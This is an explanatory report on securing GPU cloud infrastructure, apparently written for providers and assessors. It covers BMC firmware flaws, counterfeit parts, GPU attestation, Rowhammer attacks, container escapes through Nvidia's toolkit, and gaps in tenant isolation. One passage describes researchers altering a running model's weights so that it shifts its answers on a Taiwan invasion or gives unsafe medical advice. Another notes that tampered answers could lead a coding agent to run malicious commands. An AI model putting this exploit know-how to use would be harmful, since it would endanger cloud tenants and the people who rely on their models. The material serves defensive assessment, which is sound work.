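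| Unchecked input in the login code | An attacker could run code without an account | Who has reviewed or tested the code that runs before login? |
| No standard protections against memory errors | Exploits were much easier to write | Does the build include the protections that Hummel lists? |

The team then used the BMC to take over the server itself. It got into the host operating system without a password and changed the settings that control Secure Boot, which is meant to block unauthorised software at start-up. Hummel wants servers to have a dedicated root of trust for start-up and firmware updates because a BMC is too complex to be the final authority on them. Given Nvidia's results, a provider should ask what the BMC can change in the host's start-up settings, and whether anything independent of the BMC would detect the change.

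Nvidia advises buyers to ask how suppliers build, test and maintain their baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware, and to check the answers where they can. Nvidia's study of AMI's BMC firmware shows that a skilled team can learn a lot from the delivered file when the vendor won't share its source code. Nvidia benefited commercially from the study because its DGX servers depend on BMCs. AMI patched the flaws the study found and coordinated the fixes with its other customers. A small provider can't run a study like this, but it can ask its server maker whether its firmware includes those patches.

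The 18 flaws came from a single firmware package, so they don't show how many flaws BMC firmware has on average. Lee, Park and Shin write in *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities* that the security of BMC firmware has been little studied despite its importance. The problem has continued since Nvidia's fixes. In August 2026, InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* reported that researchers were still warning about weak firmware and long-standing management protocols.

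### Counterfeit and altered parts

Even a good firmware review doesn't help if the delivered server contains different parts from the one reviewed. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to prosecutors, his suppliers in China altered older, cheaper devices, some used, to look like new, more expensive models. Some had components added to bypass Cisco's authenticity checks. The motive was money, but a buyer would have had trouble distinguishing these components from ones added for spying.

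Altered firmware is harder to see than an altered circuit board. In 2021, the security firm Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the management controller firmware of HPE servers. An attacker can install something like this remotely on a genuine machine, so a provider that buys used servers or gets boards back from repair has to consider where that hardware has been.

A useful custody record lists a shipment's serial numbers and seal numbers and shows who held it, when, and in what condition they passed it on. The provider compares the serial numbers with a list that the manufacturer sends separately, because a forger can easily print papers that match the shipment. Any unexplained gap in the record is a reason to inspect. According to the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller are also reasons to inspect.

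A record depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, and it usually starts only when the hardware leaves the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism. They want chip makers to use anti-tamper measures throughout design, manufacturing and integration. If those measures are missing, a cloud provider cannot make up for them when the chip arrives.

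Thiergart and colleagues call for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, and name three techniques. X-rays can reveal an extra chip or a package whose contents don't match its label. Material analysis can show that someone has resurfaced or resoldered a part, though it may damage the part. Electrical tests can catch a chip that runs too slowly or draws too much power, but a genuine but used chip may pass them. Each method works best when the part can be compared with a known genuine one. None is likely to find a small malicious change among the billions of transistors in a GPU.

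Sometimes the provider can make an inspection unnecessary. Memory modules contain a small chip that stores the information the server needs to use them, and an attacker who overwrites it can stop the server from starting. Hummel reports that vendors have not reliably delivered these chips locked. The recommended solution is for the server to lock them each time it starts, which also protects spare modules that arrive years later.

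### How many units to test

Thiergart and colleagues want the buyer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid cryptographic proofs, and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. The draft doesn't set a sample size, and the right size depends on the fault. A flaw in the vendor's design for memory isolation would affect every unit, so testing two or three would reveal it. If someone altered a few units in transit, the buyer could need to test thousands to find one.

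Suppose that a fraction *p* of the units is bad and the provider picks *n* units at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being good, so all *n* are good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of picking at least one bad unit is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of units are bad, a random sample needs at least 299 units to have a 95% chance of including a bad one. If each bad unit in the sample has only a 50% chance of failing the test, the required sample roughly doubles, because on average only 0.5% of units would be bad and fail the test.

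| Bad units | Chance that the test catches a bad unit | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 |

The formula assumes a very large delivery. In the hypothetical cluster of 8,000 GPUs, 0.1% means eight bad GPUs, and a perfect test would need a sample of about 2,500 instead of 2,995. That is still nearly a third of the cluster, and far too many to X-ray.

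If 1% or more of a delivery is bad, there is less than a 5% chance that all 299 units in a random sample will pass a perfect test. But a clean sample doesn't make it 95% certain that the whole delivery is clean. The result also means little if staff took all 299 units from the nearest pallet, because counterfeits tend to arrive in batches.

The calculation works well when a careless distributor has mixed fake parts into the stock, because the bad units are then fairly common and nobody has chosen where they go. A spy may need only one altered server. If one of the cluster's 1,000 servers is bad, a random sample of 299 has a 29.9% chance of including it, and the provider would have to test 950 to raise that chance to 95%. The spy may also know how the servers are tested. If a BMC's malicious firmware reports the expected version when queried, every altered server passes, however large the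 sample.

Providers should run quick automated checks on every unit, such as comparing serial numbers and firmware hashes, and reserve X-rays and other slow inspections for a small random sample and any unit with a suspicious history. They can also order servers without naming the tenant and assign them at random after delivery, so that an attacker in the supply chain can't easily tell which server to alter to reach a particular tenant.

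## Checking GPU hardware in service

A GPU server that passed every test on delivery can change within a week, because staff update its firmware, technicians replace boards, and tenants run their own programs on it, sometimes with control of the whole machine. The provider therefore needs checks that it can repeat on thousands of running servers without opening them. The main check is attestation, in which a device signs a statement of its identity and the code it is running.

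### How a GPU proves what it is running

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how attestation works on Nvidia's H100 GPU. The researchers are at IBM and Ohio State University. With one standard step added (the third), the process runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the GPU. The key is unique and permanent, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. A chain of certificates links the key to Nvidia.
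2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware and measures the firmware, which means computing a hash of it. It combines its secret with some of these measurements to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU, sends it a random number. The GPU must include this number in its report, so an attacker can't reuse a report from before the machine was compromised.
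4. The GPU signs and returns the report. It has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier checks the certificates and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.
6. If a value doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. The provider would normally take the server out of service and investigate, since a failed update can look the same as tampering.

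Nvidia supplies the key, the certificates and the reference values. It also runs a verification service for customers who don't want to do the checking themselves. A provider can avoid depending on that service by running Nvidia's published verifier code on its own machines, but the code still checks the hardware against Nvidia's reference values.

The provider must still trust Nvidia, because firmware with a serious flaw, or with malicious code that an attacker added before Nvidia signed it, will match its reference value. The provider needs another way to assess the code itself, such as a firmware review before purchase.

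The provider can also record each GPU's identity and measurements on arrival. If 20 of a cluster's 8,000 GPUs later give different measurements from the rest on the same firmware version, they are worth investigating even if their values are valid under Nvidia's reference file. The BMC, network cards and main processor need separate checks, because a genuine GPU will pass attestation even in a compromised server.

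### Confidential computing and its threat model

Confidential computing keeps a tenant's data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while the machine processes it. It also protects the provider against its own suppliers. If the host's operating system or BMC is compromised, the attacker should still be unable to read the tenant's model.

Nvidia's version depends on a similar protection in the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor runs the tenant's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host can't read. The GPU can compute only on unencrypted data, so it keeps that data in a region of its own memory that the host can't access. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt data before sending it to each other, because it passes through shared memory that the host can see. Tenants don't have to change their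 programs.

According to Gu and colleagues, the design should withstand an attacker who may control the host's boot firmware, operating system and BMC. The attacker may also watch and alter traffic between the processor and GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, or unplug it and give it to another virtual machine. The threat model excludes loss of service, since anyone who controls the host can switch it off. It also excludes advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

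The tenant's virtual machine holds the encryption keys and has full control of the GPU, so an attacker who gets into it also defeats the GPU's protection. Researchers have found a long series of flaws in the Intel and AMD CPU features that protect these virtual machines. A provider that offers confidential GPUs must therefore patch its CPUs as promptly as its GPUs.

### What the IBM and Ohio State study found

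Nvidia publishes overviews of this system but keeps most details private. Gu and colleagues pieced the design together from talks, patents and Nvidia's open-source drivers, and by intercepting messages between the software and an H100. They worked out the order in which the GPU's internal processors start, and which keys protect which connections. Some questions remained open. For instance, Nvidia said in a talk that one internal processor produces the attestation report, but described a different one doing so in its patents.

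The team first tested how much of the GPU the host could still reach with confidential computing on. Their program tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control area. 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. There is no public documentation of what each position does, and the team called on Nvidia to explain why the host needs access to those 1,042.

They then examined six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

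| Data path | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted | Labels and queue positions are readable; an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted | Timing gives hints about size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | The host can see when a fault occurs; low risk |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Mostly encrypted | One set-up queue is exposed, though signatures should block altered commands |
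| Orders to wipe GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted | The host can watch the wiping and tamper with the "finished" signal |
| The tenant's programs, data and model weights | Unknown | The software is closed |

The last path matters most to a tenant, but the team couldn't verify that it was encrypted. They saw Nvidia's closed-source software fetch encryption keys for this path and inferred that it encrypts the data, but they couldn't see how it used the keys.

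On the other five paths, the team did not report reading any tenant's data or weights. Their findings would let an attacker on the host infer something about the tenant's activity and perhaps disrupt it. They reported these to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed labels and queues.

The tests covered a single H100 because the team's platform did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, though large models need more than one. The newer Blackwell generation appears to start some of its internal processors differently. A provider with Blackwell servers can use the study to decide what to ask Nvidia, but it can't assume the findings apply to its hardware.

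### Borrowed attestation reports

In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server. They placed a device between the memory and the main processor, watched the encrypted traffic, and recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. As *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains, someone with this key can make even another company's processor pass as a protected Intel one.

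The attack extends to Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 and B200 GPUs because nothing in a GPU's report ties it to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can take a valid report from their own GPU and show it to a tenant whose work is running unprotected on another GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their threat models, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia replied that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs. Much of the defence therefore depends on the building's physical security.

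A provider that owns its data centre mainly has to worry about its own staff and visiting technicians. A hyperscaler that rents GPUs from a neocloud is in a weaker position because the neocloud has physical access and supplies the reports. The hyperscaler can ask for a list identifying every GPU it is renting and reject reports from any others. This would expose a report borrowed from an unlisted GPU, but a dishonest neocloud could put that GPU on the list.

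### Memory errors that a tenant can cause

Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory keeps refreshing it. If a program reads one row of memory rapidly enough, neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit can flip before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first attack to exploit it on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out.

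The attack produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory it targeted, but a single flip can ruin a model's accuracy. In a weight stored as a 16-bit number, a few of the bits, called the exponent, set the scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit in a typical small weight multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and can outweigh the other values in the calculation. Across five image-recognition models, a single flip cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%.

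The attack assumes the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and both have data in its memory, as some cloud services allow. It also assumes error correction is off. On these GPUs, error-correcting memory stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. This uses 6.25% of the memory and slows a model's answers by up to about 10%. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but AWS and Google let tenants turn it off.

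Three later attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, did more than corrupt a model's answers. They altered the tables that control access to GPU memory and used them to take over the whole system. The IOMMU is a hardware feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only when it was off, but GPUBreach worked even when it was on. Error-correcting memory stopped all three attacks.

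In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four Nvidia workstation GPUs and produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. GPUHammer had produced 16, and the best attack between the two had produced 758. With so many flips, some fall within the same 16 bytes. The team found 387 double flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss.

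The attack crashed an A6000 GPU with error correction enabled about once an hour. The team also used it to gain administrator rights on the machine. They reported it to Nvidia in April 2026 and also alerted Google, Microsoft and AWS. Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to issue a security notice.

Three of the four GPUs came from a cloud provider that gave its tenants no way to turn on error correction. Providers renting out such cards should turn error correction on, since it still blocks the weaker attacks, and should not let tenants who don't trust each other share a card. These attacks all targeted GDDR6 memory. The H100 and similar server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the results do not transfer directly. But earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in an older generation of HBM, so providers shouldn't assume that HBM is immune.

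Providers can also watch for the attack, because the GPU counts the errors it repairs. Nvidia treats a GPU as defective after nine unrepairable errors in one section of memory, or 512 in total, so an attack can easily look like a failing part. The part is probably failing if the errors stay with one GPU as tenants change, but if they follow a tenant from one GPU to another, the provider should investigate that tenant.

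### Changing a model while it runs

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a study, conducted with Nvidia, of how an attacker could alter a model after it has loaded. A provider can compare a model file with its expected hash before loading it, but this check cannot detect later changes to the weights or the operator's instructions in memory. The study calls this an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

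The study assumed that the attacker already controlled something with enough privilege to change that memory. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the possibilities. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker with an ordinary tenant account would first have to exploit another flaw.

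The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

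Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access controls block them.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells integrity checks for GPU servers and names AI cloud providers among its customers. It also belongs to Nvidia's programme for startups, and Nvidia announced its own new security platform at about the same time. None of this undermines the demonstrations, but they aren't evidence that such attacks are common.

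An attacker with this much access could already steal data or shut the service down. Altering the weights is harder to notice, because the service keeps running, the file on disk still matches its hash, and most answers may look normal. In earlier work on BMC firmware, Nvidia gained control of the host, which shows one way an attacker could get the access assumed in the study.

Confidential computing should help, because it blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory. It would not help if the altered component were inside the tenant's virtual machine. Another defence is to check the weights again after loading, but hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the main processor can take several minutes.

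In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing on the GPU instead. Their target of less than a millisecond per gigabyte is ambitious, since just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at their example memory speed of one terabyte per second. They expect the method to be tamper-proof only with future Intel hardware, so for now an attacker who controls the host might falsify the result.

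A cheaper check is to ask the running model fixed test questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. This would catch the kind of damage GPUHammer caused, but would probably miss a change that affected only answers to questions about Taiwan.

### Between one tenant and the next

In 2019, Eclypsium showed that a change made by one tenant could outlast the rental. Its researchers rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware and added a BMC user account. They returned the server, then rented the same machine again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware, clearing the logs and replacing the passwords before each server went to another customer.

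How much the provider has to clean depends on what the last tenant controlled. A tenant in a virtual machine shouldn't have been able to reach the BMC if the isolation covered in the next section worked, but a tenant who rented the whole machine may have changed almost anything on it.

| What the last tenant may leave | How to clear it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data in main and GPU memory | Wipe the memory, reset the GPU, cut the power | That the wipe and reset both finished |
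| Data on local drives | Destroy the drive's encryption key or overwrite the data | A sample of the drive |
| Altered firmware | Reinstall a known copy | Hashes, and the GPU's attestation report |
| Changed settings, such as error correction turned off or a new BMC account | Restore the standard settings | The current settings against a saved copy |
| Damaged or failing GPU memory | Repair or replace the GPU | Error counts and a short test run |

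The GPU can store its confidential-computing setting permanently, and a change takes effect only after the next reset. The provider should therefore restore the settings, reset the GPU, and then request the attestation report.

Reinstalling firmware is safer than checking its version number, which malicious firmware can fake. But malicious firmware that handles its own updates can discard the new copy and report success. A separate root of trust, or equipment that writes directly to the memory chip, avoids this problem. The risk is still current. The firmware-security company Binarly announced two more flaws in Supermicro BMCs and warned that firmware attacks can persist for a long time and blind a server's security software.

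The provider also needs trustworthy hashes to compare against. Server makers can supply them, and companies sell collections. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a database of more than 15 million known-good firmware images. A match shows that the file is a known release, but it may be an old release with flaws that its maker has since fixed. The provider should therefore compare the file's hash with the hash of the version it meant to install.

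The provider can't rent out a server during this work. If each of the 1,000 servers in the hypothetical cluster changed tenants once a day and needed 30 minutes of cleaning, the provider would lose about 2% of its capacity, or 21 servers. With weekly changes, the loss would be only 0.3%. A provider with many short rentals could reserve a group of servers for tenants who need the whole machine and do the full firmware reinstallation only on those.

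## GPU drivers, container runtimes and isolation between customers

When tenants run their own programs on a shared GPU machine, software has to prevent each program from accessing other tenants' data. The GPU vendor writes part of this software. That part runs with high privilege, and since 2024 researchers have repeatedly found ways to use it to break out of a container.

### How a container gets access to a GPU

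A container can use only the files and devices that its configuration allows. To use a GPU, it needs access to the device and driver libraries that match the driver in the host's kernel. A tenant can't reliably include those libraries in the container image (the files from which the container starts) because the right version depends on the host. The Nvidia Container Toolkit therefore adds them when the container starts.

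Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, describes how this works with Docker, a common tool for running containers:

1. Docker turns the tenant's request into a container configuration and hands it to Nvidia's runtime, which made itself the default when the provider installed it.
2. Nvidia's runtime adds a hook, an instruction to run another program at a set moment. It then calls runc, the open-source program that actually creates the container.
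3. Partway through creating the container, runc runs the hook.
4. The hook's program runs on the host and connects the GPU devices and driver libraries to the container's files.
5. runc applies the remaining security limits and starts the tenant's program.

The danger is in the fourth step, when a privileged program works on files from the tenant's image before some of the container's limits are in force. If a malicious image can trick that program into connecting the wrong directory, the container may gain access to the host's files. These can include other tenants' data and the passwords the host uses to communicate with the rest of the cluster, so the damage may spread beyond one machine.

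All running containers on a machine share the GPU driver in the host's kernel. The provider therefore trusts Nvidia's toolkit when containers start and its driver while they run.

Most large GPU clusters run their containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which machine runs each container. Nvidia's GPU Operator installs the toolkit automatically across a Kubernetes cluster, so one outdated setting can leave the same flaw on every machine.

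### Four flaws in Nvidia's toolkit

The codes in this table are entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Severity is out of 10.

| Flaw | General cause | Severity | Affected toolkit versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked a file path, then used it after the image could change it | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | Toolkit 1.16.2 (incomplete fix); GPU Operator 24.6.2 |
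| CVE-2025-23359 | The same weakness, which the first fix had not fully closed | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | Toolkit 1.17.4; GPU Operator 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged hook accepted settings from the tenant's image | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | Toolkit 1.17.8; GPU Operator 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between checking something and using it | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | Toolkit 1.19.1 |

Wiz reported the first flaw to Nvidia on 1 September 2024, and Nvidia released a fix on 26 September. An attacker who controlled a container image could read all of the host's files and, with a further step, take over the machine. Wiz found several vulnerable cloud providers, and in some cases it could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, by Wiz researchers Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025), names Replicate and DigitalOcean as companies that worked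 with them on fixes.

Trend Micro analysed the first patch in October 2024 and found it incomplete. Yupeng (2025), a Huawei researcher, reported in *CVE-2025-23359* a bypass that affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3. A provider that had updated promptly in September was therefore still exposed until it installed version 1.17.4, which Wiz and Nvidia announced the following February, and an assessor who relied on the version number would have closed the finding too early.

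The third flaw was a simpler mistake. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook inherited settings from the tenant's image, one of which could make the hook load the tenant's code with the host's privileges. The attack needed only a three-line image definition. Wiz submitted the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix on 15 July.

The fourth flaw became public on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reproduces Nvidia's entry, which classifies it as a race between check and use, like the first two. A privileged program that handles an untrusted image's files is hard to write safely, so these flaws don't necessarily show that Nvidia is careless, and an assessor should expect a fifth. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards, so its customers had to update.

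Providers can reduce their exposure by giving containers access to GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe a device to the runtime. Wiz reports that the first flaw did not affect containers using CDI. CDI helped with the third flaw only from toolkit version 1.17.5 onwards.

### What the 37% estimate measures

When Wiz published the third flaw, it estimated that 37% of cloud environments were exposed. The estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. An environment here is presumably one organisation's set of cloud accounts.

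Many of the environments included in this number probably belong to companies that run only their own containers on machines they don't share. For those companies, the likely problem is an employee running a malicious image from the internet. *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2025) makes the number easy to misread by putting it in the same sentence as the theft of data from "all other customers" on a shared machine.

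The estimate is also of little use for judging patching, because practically every copy of the toolkit was vulnerable on the day Nvidia released the fix. It comes close to measuring how many organisations use the toolkit. Wiz's estimate for the first flaw, ten months earlier, was similar, at over 35%. A cloud provider needs to know how many of its own machines run a vulnerable version and accept images from more than one tenant.

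### Flaws in runc, the kernel and the GPU driver

runc is even more common than Nvidia's toolkit, since Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use it by default, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). In November 2025 its developers announced three flaws at once. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that each could let a container write to files that control the host's kernel, and so escape. The fixes are in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

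All three attacks need a container with an unusual arrangement of mounted files. Providers that let tenants bring their own images or build files are therefore exposed, while companies that run only images they trust are not. Each flaw has a severity score of 7.3, but Sarai calculated that score for runc alone and expects a much higher one for a networked system such as Kubernetes. A provider that sorts its patches by published score could easily give these too low a priority.

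Switching to another runtime would not have helped much. Sarai's team warned the developers of other runtimes, and two of those runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. Linux's usual access-control systems, AppArmor and SELinux, weren't reliable protection either, because one of the three flaws could bypass them. The better defence was to give the administrator account inside a container no special rights on the host. Few providers can make that change quickly, so the assessor should ask about it before another flaw appears.

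In June 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a Linux kernel flaw from 2022. The Taiwanese technology site iThome lists the flaw on its page about container escapes (*容器逃逸*).

NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, announced on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had broken in through flaws in Nvidia GPU drivers. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, the attacker reached a container, and malicious code was later found on some hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. As of 7 December, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

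NHN Cloud has not named the Nvidia driver flaws used in the attack on its hypervisor. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that Nvidia had published five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, two months before NHN Cloud logged the first intrusion attempt, but it isn't known whether the attacker used any of them. Other providers therefore can't check whether they have the same flaws. They can only make sure that their drivers include the September fixes and look for traffic to the two addresses that NHN Cloud published.

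Attackers can also target GPU monitoring software. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's DCGM Exporter that left hundreds of GPU servers open to attack from the internet. If the monitoring crashed, a provider that relies on error counts to notice a memory attack would stop receiving them, though the crash itself would not expose data.

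### Comparing ways to separate tenants

A provider can choose how much its tenants share. Separating them more prevents some suppliers' code from exposing one tenant to another, but it usually introduces other code that can.

| Method | What tenants share | Main cost | Whose work the provider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, GPU driver, runtime and toolkit | Very little | The developers of Linux and runc; Nvidia |
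| Container with a sandboxed kernel | The same parts, with less direct access to the kernel | Slower system requests; some programs don't work | All of the above, plus the sandbox's developers |
| Virtual machine with its own GPUs | Hypervisor, processor and host firmware | Reserved memory, slower start-up, less flexible sharing | The developers of the hypervisor; the processor maker |
| Whole server | Network, storage and management systems, but no machine at the same time | Unused GPUs; cleaning between tenants | The makers of the BMC and network cards; whoever wrote the installation software |

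Google's gVisor, the best-known sandboxed kernel, is a program that imitates a kernel and handles most of a container's requests, so few reach the host's real kernel. It is a sensible defence against kernel flaws, but GPU work still has to reach Nvidia's driver on the host. It also didn't stop the first toolkit flaw. Wiz confirmed that a malicious image could still get the host's files into the sandbox, although the last step, taking over the host, needed changes on some versions of Linux. Ben Sasson and Riancho still recommend gVisor as safer than ordinary containers, which is reasonable despite this failure.

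**Virtual machines.** Each tenant has its own kernel and its own copy of the GPU driver and toolkit. An attacker who escapes from a container reaches only the virtual machine that the same tenant already rents. Wiz recommends at least one barrier this strong between customers. This arrangement works best when each GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time. Virtual machines that share a GPU also share Nvidia's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host and has had its own flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025) records one that allowed a virtual machine to reach resources outside its share and could disrupt the service. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes a memory error that affected both the manager and the ordinary Linux driver.

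Virtual machines can also fail to isolate customers. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in Vercel's live service. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. In the NHN Cloud breach, the attacker got from a container to the hypervisors, but NHN Cloud has not explained how. The company afterwards disabled part of a compromised management tool, so the attacker may have used stolen access to that tool rather than breaking out of a virtual machine.

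Running a container inside a virtual machine means that an attacker needs two flaws, one in the container software and one in the hypervisor. This second barrier is worth most to a provider that patches well, because a provider that is slow to update one is probably slow to update the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has an exploitable container flaw open 10% of the time and an exploitable hypervisor flaw open 2% of the time. If the two are unrelated, both are open 0.2% of the time. If every hypervisor flaw were open while a container flaw was also open, both would be open 2% of the time, ten times as often.

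A tenant with a whole server shares it with no other tenants, so flaws in the toolkit or driver mostly affect only that tenant. However, a tenant that needs three GPUs may have to pay for eight. The tenant also gets full control of the machine, which makes it more important to protect the BMC, the network cards and the cluster's network from whoever controls the host.

### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

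SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested how well providers separate their tenants. From April to July 2026, it examined 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth and many smaller offerings more lightly. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the results.

The testers compared software versions with published security notices, checked settings, and used AI models to help build demonstrations of known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. They found no new flaws.

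| Shared system | What was wrong | What the testers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster | Tenants' containers on the same machines, very old software, control services open to the internet | Run code in a second tenant account |
| Monitoring | An access key with rights to every tenant's records | Read activity data for all tenants |
| InfiniBand network at one provider | Default network group still active | List 532 machine names and endpoints |
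| InfiniBand network at another | Same mistake, and no key protecting device settings | Find 80 machines on the network |
| Container toolkit at several providers | No fix for the flaw of July 2025 | Escape from the container with full administrator rights |
| Network card on at least one machine | A management link open to the tenant's host | Potentially reach the computer inside the card |

They also found open BMC networks and storage systems that didn't enforce access rules. Across all these failures, they saw information about banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and one country's national intelligence agency.

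**The Kubernetes cluster** had the worst combination of weaknesses. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but it ran different tenants' containers on the same machines. All the installed software was at least two years out of date. The rules meant to block traffic between tenants didn't work properly, and the service that starts containers on each machine was reachable from the internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible attacks on another tenant and built one in an afternoon. To avoid touching anyone's data, they asked the provider for a second account and attacked that.

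Another customer on the cluster was a company that sells answers from open AI models to the public. The testers didn't attack it, but they point out that an attacker could read its customers' questions and alter the answers. A coding agent that received an altered answer might then run a malicious command on a customer's computer. A provider assessing such a company as a supplier would miss this risk unless it asked where the company rents its GPUs.

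The monitoring system gave each tenant its own dashboard but did not separate access to the underlying records. The testers' dashboard first showed them another tenant's machine by mistake. They then found that the key behind the dashboard could read every tenant's records, including GPU use, project names and the number of requests to AI models.

InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers, uses membership keys to decide which machines can see each other. At one provider, the testers' machines belonged both to their own private group and to the default group that contained everyone. The testers could find 80 machines on the network, but their own four couldn't reach one another. The provider replied that it had rushed to set up the cluster for the test and had not finished commissioning it.

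Nvidia's BlueField network cards have their own processor, memory and Linux system. Cloud providers use them to keep tenants' networks separate. By default, the card trusts the host's administrator, who on a rented server is often the tenant. Nvidia also offers a mode that prevents the host from controlling the card. Because the card stores its own software, reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't remove changes that the previous tenant made to the card.

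The container tests support the case for virtual machines. At several providers, the testers escaped from a container and gained full control of the machine underneath, but that machine was itself a virtual machine, so they reached no other customer's data. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so these tests don't show how well it would have resisted an attack. Their summary also mentions breakouts from virtual machines, but the examples they describe in detail involve containers.

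An unnamed, lower-rated provider failed four version checks, and its version of Docker had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code on the host. One Azure environment passed all four checks, but another Azure environment ran an Nvidia driver older than SemiAnalysis's recommended minimum. An assessor who checks one of a supplier's products therefore can't assume that the others are equally up to date.

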